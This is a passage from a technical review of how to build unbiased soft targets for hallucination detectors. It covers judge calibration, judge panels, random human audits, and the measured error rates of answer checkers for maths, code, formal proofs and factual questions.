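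In the example with pooled rates, the expected shares of 0.23 and 0.82 are in the right order, so an increasing curve can map them to 0.20 and 0.80. The inverted formula could not do this with a single pair of rates.

However, the expected shares must rank the questions in the same order as p. The question with brief answers from the earlier example has p = 0.30 and an expected share of 0.32, while the one with elaborate answers has p = 0.20 and an expected share of 0.53. With equal numbers of both kinds, the human marks fall where the algorithm requires them to rise, so it assigns 0.25 to every question. These targets are perfectly calibrated, since a quarter of the answers with a target of 0.25 are wrong, but none of them equals the p of its question.

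In a starker example from Ushio and colleagues, a model always answers half the questions correctly and always answers the other half incorrectly. A target of 0.5 for every question is perfectly calibrated but gives the detector no information about which questions the model gets wrong. Calibration concerns averages over questions with the same target, and those questions may have very different error rates.

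Noise in the shares causes a similar problem even with a perfect judge. A share of 0 out of 10 can come from a question with p = 0 or from one with p = 0.15, and the curve must give both the same value. If true error rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ideal curve is Laplace's rule, (T + 1)/(N + 2), so with N = 10 a question that the model always gets right receives a target of 0.083. The error bound that Ushio and colleagues prove in their later paper contains a term for this noise, and that term shrinks with more verdicts per question but not with more questions.

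It is therefore safer to apply the curve to the trained detector's outputs than to its targets. Each output draws on many similar questions, so it contains less sampling noise. The developer can fit the curve on a few hundred held-out questions with human marks.

Ushio and colleagues' guarantees cover summary figures, such as the lowest error any classifier could achieve, not the accuracy of single items. In a test on six real datasets with known amounts of added label noise, isotonic regression was among the best three of ten calibration methods on five. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, was among the best three on all six and may suit a developer with few human marks.

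### Judges that report probabilities

A judge can also report how likely an answer is to be wrong, and the developer can average these probabilities instead of the verdicts. Language models tend to overstate their confidence, so the developer has to calibrate the probabilities first. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear probe on the judge's hidden states to predict whether its verdict is right. The judges in this paper choose the better of two responses. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters.

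| Test set | Confidence stated in words | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe was trained on data from PPE but not from the other two sets. On RewardBench, where the judge is usually right, the probe was too conservative and did worse than both other methods. It used about a tenth as much computation as repeated judging.

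A judge that is well calibrated over a dataset still does not give unbiased targets. In the earlier example with a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and 30% of all answers wrong, a calibrated judge with no other information would assign a probability of error of 0.80 to the answers it rejects and 0.02 to those it accepts. These probabilities average 0.10 for a question the model always answers correctly and 0.76 for one it always gets wrong. The raw verdicts would average 0.10 and 0.95, so calibration moves the second target further from its true value of 1.

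A calibrated probability depends on how common wrong answers are in the dataset, and that frequency does not apply to a single question. To correct for this, the developer can measure the judge's average report on correct answers and on incorrect answers in the calibration set, then subtract the first average from a question's mean report and divide by the second average minus the first. This is the inverted formula again. As before, it recovers p, the question's rate of wrong answers, on average if both averages apply to that question.

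Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, use "unbiased" in a different sense. They measure how far a judge's scores move when, for example, a response's formatting changes. They then shrink the scores and add random noise, so that such changes are unlikely to shift them by more than a chosen amount. They aim for the judgment the judge would have given without the unwanted influence, which they note may be incorrect. A judge that rejects a bare "Lewis" in every format would pass this test and still produce biased targets.

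### Panels of judges

If three judges make independent mistakes, their pattern of agreement contains enough information to estimate each one's error rates without a human calibration set. Dawid and Skene published a method for doing this in 1979, but it relies on that independence. Suppose each of three judges rejects 10% of correct answers. With independent errors, they would disagree on 27% of the correct answers. If all three reject the same ones, they never disagree on correct answers, and the method would estimate a as 0 and leave the bias in place.

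*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent such judges are, using a panel of nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the tasks, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, used 1,000 items each, with 100 human labels per item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in AlphaNLI they decide which of two explanations fits a story better. In RewardBench, they choose the better of two responses.

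| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. Choosing models from different developers hardly reduced the correlation, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

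Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A developer who treated unanimous verdicts as true labels would therefore include the judges' shared mistakes in the calibration set. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority on MNLI, at 70.7%, and closed at most about a tenth of the gap to independent voting on any task.

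The many ambiguous items in MNLI could exaggerate the problem, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has definite answers. Comparing an answer with a reference may be easier than these tasks, but it adds another source of shared error. Every judge sees the same reference and may reject a true answer that contradicts it, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues found.

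A panel therefore cannot replace human marks, but the developer can treat its majority verdict as that of a single judge, measure its rates a and b on human-marked answers, and use them in the inverted formula. With the same marks, the developer can check whether the panel has a higher J than its best member. On three of Kohli's four tasks, the best member was more accurate than the panel.

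## Correcting targets with a random sample of human labels

The inverted formula gives unbiased targets only if a and b are correct for every question, and few developers can measure them for each question. A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimates of the judge's error rates. People check each sampled answer with a known probability q, and the developer uses any judge mistakes they find to correct the targets.

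### The audited target

For one sampled answer, let Z be the judge's verdict and H the label a person would give, with 1 again meaning incorrect. Let R be 1 if a person checks the answer and 0 otherwise. The corrected verdict is

C = Z + (R/q)(H − Z).

For a given answer, Z and H are fixed and only R is random. Its average is q, so

E[C] = Z + (q/q)(H − Z) = H.

The proof assumes nothing about the judge, whose errors may depend on length, wording or subject and may cluster on certain questions. If the human labels are right, the average of C over a question's ten answers is an unbiased estimate of that question's p.

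With q = 0.05, the corrected verdicts are:

| Verdict | Human label | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

A caught error counts 20 times because people catch only one error in 20.

In the Sinclair Lewis example, three judge errors moved the target from 0.4 to 0.5. An audit at q = 0.05 misses all three 86% of the time and leaves the target at 0.5. If it catches only one of the rejected "Lewis" answers, the target drops to −1.5, and if it catches only the accepted Upton Sinclair answer, the target rises to 2.5. The corrected target averages exactly 0.4 over all possible audits.

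### Noise in single targets and in averages

When the verdict and the human label differ, the correction is 1/q or −1/q with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is (1 − q)/q. When they agree, the correction is always 0. If the judge errs on a share e of answers, the audit therefore adds a variance of

e(1 − q)/q

per answer. For e = 0.10 and q = 0.05 this is 1.9, while the variance of a true 0-or-1 label is never more than 0.25.

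The next table shows the effect for questions with p = 0.20 and ten answers each. The judge rejects 12.5% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, so it errs on 10% of all answers.

| Share of answers checked | Typical miss, one question | Typical miss, average of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.100 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| All | 0.13 | 0.004 |

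For a single question, a 5% audit makes the target much worse, but over a thousand similar questions it cuts the error from 0.10 to 0.014. The noisy targets are therefore better for training if there are enough questions.

The checking probability q can differ between answers. It can depend on anything the developer knows before a person checks the answer, such as the judge's verdict or the answer's length, as long as each correction uses that answer's own q. For a fixed number of checks, the added variance is lowest when q is proportional to the square root of the judge's error rate on that kind of answer. Suppose half the answers are short and half are long, and the judge errs on 4% of the short ones and 19% of the long ones, about what Valjakka and colleagues found for their best judges. Checking 5% of each adds a variance of 2.19 per answer. Checking 3.1% of the short answers and 6.9%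 of the long ones takes the same number of checks and adds 1.91.

Every answer must have a nonzero probability of being checked by a person. If people check only the answers that the judge rejected, they never find the ones it wrongly accepted, and the average target stays too low by bp.

The checks must also be random in practice. If annotators skip obscure questions, the developer no longer knows each answer's chance of being labeled. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulated this kind of selection in human ratings of chatbot responses. With standard corrections, the confidence intervals missed the true average rating far too often. Their alternative reweights the ratings, but it needs a good model of either the ratings or how raters and responses entered the sample. A developer who draws the sample at random and gets a label for every answer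 drawn doesn't need either model.

### Training on targets outside 0 and 1

Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the expected training objective is the same as if people had labeled every answer. On an actual dataset, however, the loss again has no lower bound when targets fall outside 0 to 1, and audited targets can fall far outside that range. Suppose each question has ten answers, the judge errs on 10% of answers, and people check 5%. About 1 in 20 questions will then have at least one caught error, which usually moves the question's target by 2. In a training set of 20,000 questions, about 1,000 will have such extreme targets, and a probe with 4,096 weights has considerable freedom to fit them.

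Squared error or bounded predictions solve this problem here too. A flexible probe can still memorize the extreme targets with either one, so the developer also needs to limit the size of the weights or stop training early.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, ran into this instability when training image classifiers. They had human labels for some images and labels from a "teacher" model for all of them. Their loss has three parts:

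- the average loss on the teacher's labels over all images;
- minus the average loss on the teacher's labels over the human-labeled images;
- plus the average loss on the human labels over those same images.

With cross-entropy, this objective again gives the audited target, where q is the share of images that people labeled. Minimizing it directly with the usual step-by-step training could be unstable, so Zhu and colleagues multiplied its last two parts by a weight that rose gradually to 1. Until the weight reaches 1, the objective keeps some of the teacher's bias.

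### Predicting the human label first

The developer can reduce the noise by starting from a better guess than the raw verdict. Let g be a prediction of the human label, between 0 and 1, from a model that uses the verdict and other features such as answer length. The corrected verdict becomes

C = g + (R/q)(H − g).

The same proof shows that its average is H, no matter how poor g is. The added variance is now (1 − q)/q times the average of (H − g)². For raw verdicts, that average is e.

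Even a model that uses only the verdict can help. With the support prompt, GPT-5 mini rejected 201 of Llama-3-8B's 300 answers, of which 131 were wrong. It accepted 99, of which 3 were wrong. The fitted predictions are 0.65 for a rejected answer and 0.03 for an accepted one. The table gives the average squared gap between the human label and each starting point.

| Starting point | Support prompt | Factual prompt |
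|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 0.243 | 0.120 |
| Prediction from the verdict | 0.162 | 0.106 |
| Overall error rate, no judge | 0.247 | 0.247 |

Using raw verdicts from the support prompt is barely better than having no judge. Fitting a model first removes a third of the added variance with the support prompt and about an eighth with the factual prompt. Features that show where the judge errs would reduce the added variance further.

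The developer has to fit g without the labels that will later correct it. If a flexible model memorizes the human label of every checked answer, H − g is zero for those answers, the correction vanishes, and the targets for unchecked answers keep any bias the model has. Cross-fitting prevents this. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts, fits a model on the human labels in four of them, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until every part has predictions from a model fitted without its labels. All ten answers to a question should go in the same part, because they often repeat the same wording and judge error.

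The audit term removes a bias that g has when it depends on the verdict alone. Such a g pulls the targets for easy and hard questions towards the dataset average, as a calibrated judge's probabilities do. Training on g itself would give less noisy targets that always stay between 0 and 1, but would leave this bias in place.

### Design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference

Social scientists and statisticians developed these corrections to estimate summary quantities. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning for researchers who have a language model label thousands of documents and run a regression on the labels. The method uses the formula for C with a cross-fitted g. "Design-based" means that the guarantee comes from the sampling design, which the researcher controls, and not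 from assumptions about the model's errors.

They tested it on 18 datasets. In one, GPT-3 labeled congressional bills as being about the economy or not, and a logistic regression related the labels to three traits of the legislator who proposed the bill. Of the four methods they compared, only human labels alone and the audited labels gave low bias and reliable confidence intervals, and the audited labels had a 14% smaller typical error. On the other 17, the task was to estimate how common a category is, with 100 human labels each. Three of the results, in percentage points except for accuracy, were:

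| Task | Model's accuracy | Bias of raw labels | Typical error, human labels alone | Typical error, audited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Figurative language | 64% | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The audit removed nearly all the bias, even for toxicity, where the bias was very large. The audited estimates were modestly more precise than estimates using the human labels alone. They were about as precise as estimates from 135 human labels on misinformation and 104 on toxicity.

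Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea. It averages the model's labels over a large sample and adds the average difference between human and model labels in a small one. A later version, PPI++, also scales the model's labels by a weight estimated from the data. The idea is older than language models. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original estimator is the same as the difference estimator of survey sampling. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) traces the idea to medical statistics, where a blood enzyme level might stand in for heart muscle damage. It also adds a cross-fitted recalibration step much like the fitted g above.

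A linear probe resembles these applications because it is itself a logistic regression, and the equations that Egami and colleagues solve are the ones that minimize cross-entropy on the corrected targets. But their regression had three explanatory variables, and a probe can have thousands. They also say that tasks that require classifying each individual document are outside the method's scope. Their confidence intervals concern the regression's coefficients, so they do not guarantee that a detector's prediction for any one question is accurate.

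### Training classifiers with the correction

Results from training classifiers are encouraging but uneven. On a 100-class image dataset where people had labeled 20% of the images, Zhu and colleagues' corrected loss raised one network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points over mixing human and teacher labels without a correction. On a version of the dataset with about a twelfth as many images, the correction changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. In detecting objects in driving scenes, it raised average precision from 11.6 to 12.3 with a sixteenth of the human labels but lowered it from 28.4 to 27.5 with a quarter of them.

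Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't fear the unlabelled*, applied a similar correction to classifiers that learn partly from their own guesses. In a toy example with two overlapping classes, ordinary training on guessed labels underestimated the probability of one class in the region of overlap, while the corrected version learned it accurately. They report that the corrected classifiers were never worse than the ordinary ones in their experiments and were generally better calibrated, which matters for a detector because its output should be a usable probability. The correction stays unbiased for any weight on the guessed labels, so a developer can choose the weight that gives the least noise. It requires that the examples people label be chosen purely at random.

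None of these experiments trained a hallucination detector, but adding an audit to an existing pipeline would be simple. Salehmohamed and colleagues, for example, store the verdicts of their language-model judge, Mistral-7B, and use them as the main training signal for their probes. A developer who stores verdicts this way could have people check a random 5% of them and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

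### Errors in the human labels

The audit makes the expected target match the human checkers' labels, so their mistakes bias it just as a judge's would. If they mislabel 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, the expected target for a question with p = 0.20 is 0.23. Checking more answers doesn't remove this bias.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) shows that errors in human labels can seriously bias an estimate. In its simulations, two annotators labeled a random 10% of the items, and both found the same items difficult. They often made the same errors, so taking the majority label did not cancel them. For an estimate whose true value was 1, treating the majority label as the truth caused a bias of at least 0.41, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

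Their remedy is a second audit inside the first. An expert reviews a random share s of the answers that people have checked. If the expert's label is A, the developer replaces H with

H + (V/s)(A − H),

where V is 1 if the expert reviewed the answer and 0 otherwise. On average this equals A, for the same reason that C equals H. Chew and Williams again put a cross-fitted prediction in place of the raw labels. Compared with using the expert's labels alone, the method lowered the typical error by 17% and 10% in two simulations and by about 1% in a third, where the annotators were very unreliable and the expert reviewed few answers. In a test on Wikipedia comments, it lowered the error by 15%.

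The second audit adds variance equal to the annotators' error rate times (1 − s)/(qs). Suppose the annotators err on 5% of answers, the judge errs on 10%, q is 0.05 and the expert reviews a quarter of the checked answers (s = 0.25). The added variance per answer then rises from 1.9 to 4.9. Using only the expert's labels would add 7.9. Experts can concentrate on answers where two annotators disagree, but they must also review some where the annotators agree, since both annotators can make the same mistake. Any errors the expert makes will remain in the targets.

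### Comparison with human labels alone

A developer with enough human labeling time for an audit can also do without the judge. At a minute per answer, checking 5% of the answers that Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled from one model would take about 170 hours. In the same time, people could mark one random answer to each of about 10,250 questions. Those marks are already unbiased targets between 0 and 1, with none of the training problems above. The judge is worth using only if the audited targets are less noisy than these marks.

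For a group of questions with the same true error rate p, the variance of a human label is p(1 − p). Raw verdicts help only if the judge's error rate e is lower than that variance. The table shows how many ordinary human labels one check is worth when people check a small share of the answers. It uses GPT-5 mini's rates with the factual prompt, a = 0.09 and b = 0.16, and assumes they hold in every group.

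| True error rate of the group | Audit of raw verdicts | Audit with a prediction fitted to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

On the easiest questions, auditing the judge's raw verdicts makes each human label half as informative as it would be without the judge, because the judge's false rejections add more noise than its verdicts remove. Fitting a prediction first fixes this, but each human check is still at most as informative as 2.3 human labels used alone.

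*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge's verdicts are used to help estimate a model's accuracy, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed for the same precision by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. This factor is at most 2 when the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the model answers correctly, however many verdicts the developer collects. In the paper's experiments, the factor was often well below 2, and with plain verdicts it exceeded 2 only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. High agreement doesn't guarantee any savings. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with people on 95% of answers but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

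Estimating how much to trust the judge also adds error. Mani and colleagues show that with few human labels, PPI++ can do worse than those labels alone. With normally distributed data and cross-fitting, it helps only if the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 200. Verdicts are not normally distributed, but the rule gives a rough guide. For Mistral Large on Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, where Fiedler measured J = 0.09, the correlation is about 0.08. A developer would need about 300 human labels before that judge helped, and even then it could save less than 1% of the human work.

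Larger savings in human labels require a judge that is much more accurate than the model it judges. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. Their judges had to answer the questions themselves, and they expect larger savings where checking an answer is substantially easier than producing it. Checking can be that much easier when the judge has a reliable reference answer. In a group with p = 0.20, a judge that errs on 1% of answers would make each human check as informative as about 16 ordinary labels.

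## Tasks on which answers can be checked reliably

If a judge's false rejection and false acceptance rates are both at most 0.01, no expected target is off by more than 0.01, so a developer can skip the corrections. Measured error rates only partly support the common view that answers to multiple-choice tests, maths problems, programming tasks and formal proofs can be checked reliably.

### Multiple choice

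On multiple-choice questions, the judge compares the model's letter with the one stored in the dataset. It errs if the stored letter is wrong or if it cannot find the model's choice in a wordy answer. A developer can prevent the second problem by allowing only a letter as the answer. The judge's error rates a and b are then close to 0 on questions with a correct key, and the soft target is an unbiased estimate of p.

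p counts lucky guesses as correct. A model that guesses at random has p = 0.90 with ten options and p = 0.75 with four. This makes p the right target for a detector that predicts wrong answers, but not for one that predicts missing knowledge. If a model doesn't know the answer with probability u, and guesses at random when it doesn't, the expected target is 0.90u with ten options and 0.75u with four. Guessing therefore has the same effect as a false acceptance rate of 0.10 or 0.25. Dividing by 0.90 or 0.75 recovers u only if the guesses really are random. A model that can rule out six of ten options will guess right one time in four. A model that always picks C when unsure will be right on those questions only when C is the correct answer.

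Soft targets did much worse than greedy labels on MMLU-Pro, even though its answers are the easiest to check. Reliable checking keeps the target unbiased, but repeated sampling adds information only if the model's answers vary. When a model nearly always picks the same letter, ten samples give the same label as one greedy answer. That would explain similar results from the two kinds of target, but not soft targets doing much worse, so the cause may lie in the training.

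Multiple-choice questions can directly test whether sampling noise explains a probe's poor performance. If the model answers immediately with a letter, the probabilities it assigns to the letters determine p, its chance of answering correctly, without any sampling. A developer could train one probe on these exact values and another on the share of correct answers in ten samples. If both did badly, sampling noise could not be the reason.

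Maths and programming may suit soft targets better. A model usually writes out several steps before it reaches a result, so it can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A program can also check the result.

### Mathematics with a final answer

A rule-based checker extracts the model's final answer, usually from a box that the prompt asks for. It converts the answer to a standard form and compares it with the reference as text, a number or an algebraic expression. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on problems from four datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgments as ground truth after finding that these agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples (kappa of 0.93).

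More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. Gupta and Joshi give the average as 86% to 93%, so a, the share of correct answers rejected, is between 0.07 and 0.14. A question that the model always answers correctly therefore gets an expected target of about 0.1 instead of 0.

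The false acceptance rate b is harder to infer, because precision also depends on how many answers are wrong. With a = 0.14, a precision of 99% is consistent with b as high as 0.02 if 30% of answers are wrong, and as high as 0.08 if only 10% are.

False rejections became more common as the answering model improved. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve more complex problems, whose answers the rules are more likely to misjudge. The rules also work less well in other subjects. On a general science dataset, the Hugging Face checker accepted only 47% of correct answers, so a question the model always gets right would have an expected target of 0.53 instead of 0.

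A larger audit suggests a similar false rejection rate in maths, although its best-known figure looks much worse. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of about 250,000 maths problems four times. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the answers that were in the required format. Two language models then marked the rejected answers again, and Xu and colleagues counted the 87,000 that both accepted, or 38.5%, as correct. They checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

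The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's answers. The model wrote about a million answers in total. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all of the rest, it rejected about 10% of the correct answers.

Some questions get more of these rejections than others. Xu and colleagues also trained models on 5,000 hard problems, with eight answers per problem at each step. At one point, the checker rejected all eight answers to 50% of the problems, while the language models rejected all eight for only 35%. Using the checker's verdicts as soft targets would have made about 30% of the targets equal to 1 too high.

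Many false rejections have trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checker configurations on reference answers rewritten without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With one library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures are not estimates of *a*. But they suggest that removing stray spaces and final punctuation before comparing answers would be an easy improvement.

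One of the four configurations could not process 12.7% of the rewrites and gave no verdict on them. If a developer records these failures as 1, they become false rejections. The same configuration accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. It therefore accepted every off-by-one answer that Xin tried when the reference was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000. If a model always miscounts by one on a problem with an answer that large, this checker gives it a target of 0 instead of 1.

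Judges' error rates are much higher on problems whose answers are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues collected 250 such problems, and *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used them to test several judges on 750 answers from three models. The last two columns apply the measured rates to single questions.

| Judge | a | b | Expected target at p = 0.20 | Expected target at p = 0.80 |
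|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 90% | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Math-Verify, used directly | 61% | 1.6% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Math-Verify, as built into a training library | 32% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Language model trained to check answers | 51% | 6% | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Reward model, lenient threshold | 8% | 46% | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The reward model, which scores the quality of a solution, has the least biased target at p = 0.20 and the most biased at p = 0.80. Its many false acceptances happen to offset its false rejections on easier questions. The two versions of Math-Verify use the same underlying checker, but one rejected nearly twice as many correct answers as the other, so a developer should measure the error rates of the exact configuration that will produce the targets.

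Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model can make grading less accurate. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Combining rules with a language model can work better. Huang and colleagues applied the rules first and used a language model to check only the answers that the rules rejected. With a small general-purpose model, this method accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers and kept precision above 98%. General-verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted 86% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

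Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct and the rules reject 56 (8%) of the correct ones. General-verifier would recover about 48 of these and wrongly accept about five incorrect answers. That would lower a from 0.08 to about 0.01 and raise b by about 0.02.

Huang and colleagues warn that some trained checkers are easy to fool in reinforcement learning. This matters less for a detector, because the answers it trains on are fixed.

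### Computer programs

For programming tasks, the judge runs the model's code on a set of tests and compares the results with the expected ones. False acceptances are the main concern, because a program that passes every test may still fail on an input the tests do not cover. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) addressed this with EvalPlus, a system that generates many more tests for existing benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, lowered measured success by up to 19.3–28.9%.

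Later work counted accepted programs that failed a stricter check. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, using about three original tests per task and about 105 from EvalPlus. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, where models fix problems in real software projects. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined human submissions to AtCoder, a programming contest site. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took model-written bug fixes that passed its own tests but differed from the stored solution, and submitted them to the official judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises.

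| Original tests | Accepted programs | Share that failed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | samples from a small model | 15.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 fixes by 30 leading agents | 19.8% |
| AtCoder's official tests | people's contest submissions | 2.9% |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 216 bug fixes | 1.9% |

Contest tests did much better than MBPP's three tests per task, probably because their writers set out to catch wrong solutions. The rate for bug fixes may be low partly because a model that starts from a nearly correct program has fewer ways to go wrong.

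A program that fails a stricter test is not always wrong. While training the same small model, Zhang collected 2,821 programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones, and classified each one using written rules and human review. Only 47.57% were wrong. The others failed because the extra tests contained mistakes, used invalid inputs or a different convention, or ran out of time. For two other models, the shares of wrong programs were 45.37% and 62.78%.

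The 15.3% in the table comes from programs that Zhang sampled before training, so the 47.57% may not apply to them. If it did, about 7% of the accepted programs would be wrong. Zhang's own, less thorough adjustment for faulty tests gives 13.71%. Both figures are shares of accepted programs, so neither is b. If 40% of all the model's programs are wrong and the tests reject no correct ones, these figures imply a b of 0.12 to 0.24. A task that the model always gets wrong would then have an expected target of 0.76 to 0.88 instead of 1.

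The errors are concentrated in certain tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and classed 77 of the 250 training tasks as leaky because some of their programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the accepted programs on leaky tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Most targets would be nearly unbiased, but those for leaky tasks could be far too low.

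A developer who has already sampled ten programs per task can find many of these tasks by running the programs through a second set of tests. When the two sets disagree, someone has to inspect the task, because Zhang's audit found the extra tests wrong about half the time. Dropping the doubtful tasks would be quicker, but it would change the mix of tasks the detector learns from.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. Even if none of the unaudited problems had such tests, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be affected. A correct solution to one of these problems may still get a target of 1.

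This fault is much worse in tests written by language models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that these tests accepted only 4% to 44% of correct programs, which means an a of 0.56 to 0.96. About seven in ten of the generated test sets stated a wrong expected result. Discarding every set that a known correct solution failed reduced a to 0.05 or less, and the remaining sets still rejected 83% to 100% of wrong programs. A developer can easily run this check if the dataset includes one correct solution per task.

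### Formal proofs

When a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. With strict settings and an up-to-date version of Lean, the kernel makes essentially no errors about whether a proof establishes the formal statement. But the formal statement may differ from the problem its writer meant to express.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports the results of automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems. Across 13 published versions with about 10,000 entries, the checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. These counts do not give an error rate, because many entries are versions of the same problem and some warnings are false alarms.

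Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. Lean defines division by zero as zero, and if a problem declares its variables as natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also zero. A translator who forgets this can turn a true statement into a false one. Other translations left out a condition or part of the question. One problem had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a model could prove it without doing the intended mathematics.

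A formal statement can be unprovable or easier than the original problem, and both faults affect soft targets. If the statement is unprovable, every attempt fails and the target is 1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements that two proof-writing models had failed to prove, after which one model solved three and the other solved two. If the statement is easier than the original, the target is too low. In both cases, the target is biased only if the detector is supposed to predict success on the original problem, rather than whether the model can prove the formal statement.

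Language models can help compare the two versions, but they raise many false alarms, so people would still have to review the flagged problems. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

The surrounding software can also accept an invalid proof. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 allowed one command to report success without producing a properly checked proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a corrected version of Lean, listing the assumptions behind each proof and forbidding commands that bypass the kernel.

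A model's answer to a question in ordinary language must be translated into a formal statement before a proof checker can verify it. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that does this translation and then tries to prove the statement. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong (84.5% precision), even though the proof checker almost never makes mistakes.

### Short factual answers

A short factual question can be almost as easy to mark as a maths problem if it has one definite answer that doesn't change over time. The judge's error rate then depends on the reference answer and the length of the model's response. The best language-model judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues disagreed with the annotator on at most 5% of short answers. If the error rates a and b are both 0.05, expected targets run from 0.05 to 0.95.

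Benchmarks with checked reference answers reduce the grading errors that wrong references cause. OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of short questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer. It contained some wrong labels and many near-duplicates, so Google researchers filtered it in 2025 to produce SimpleQA Verified, which has 1,000 questions. Both sets were designed to be difficult, so a developer would also need easier questions to train a detector on the full range of error rates.

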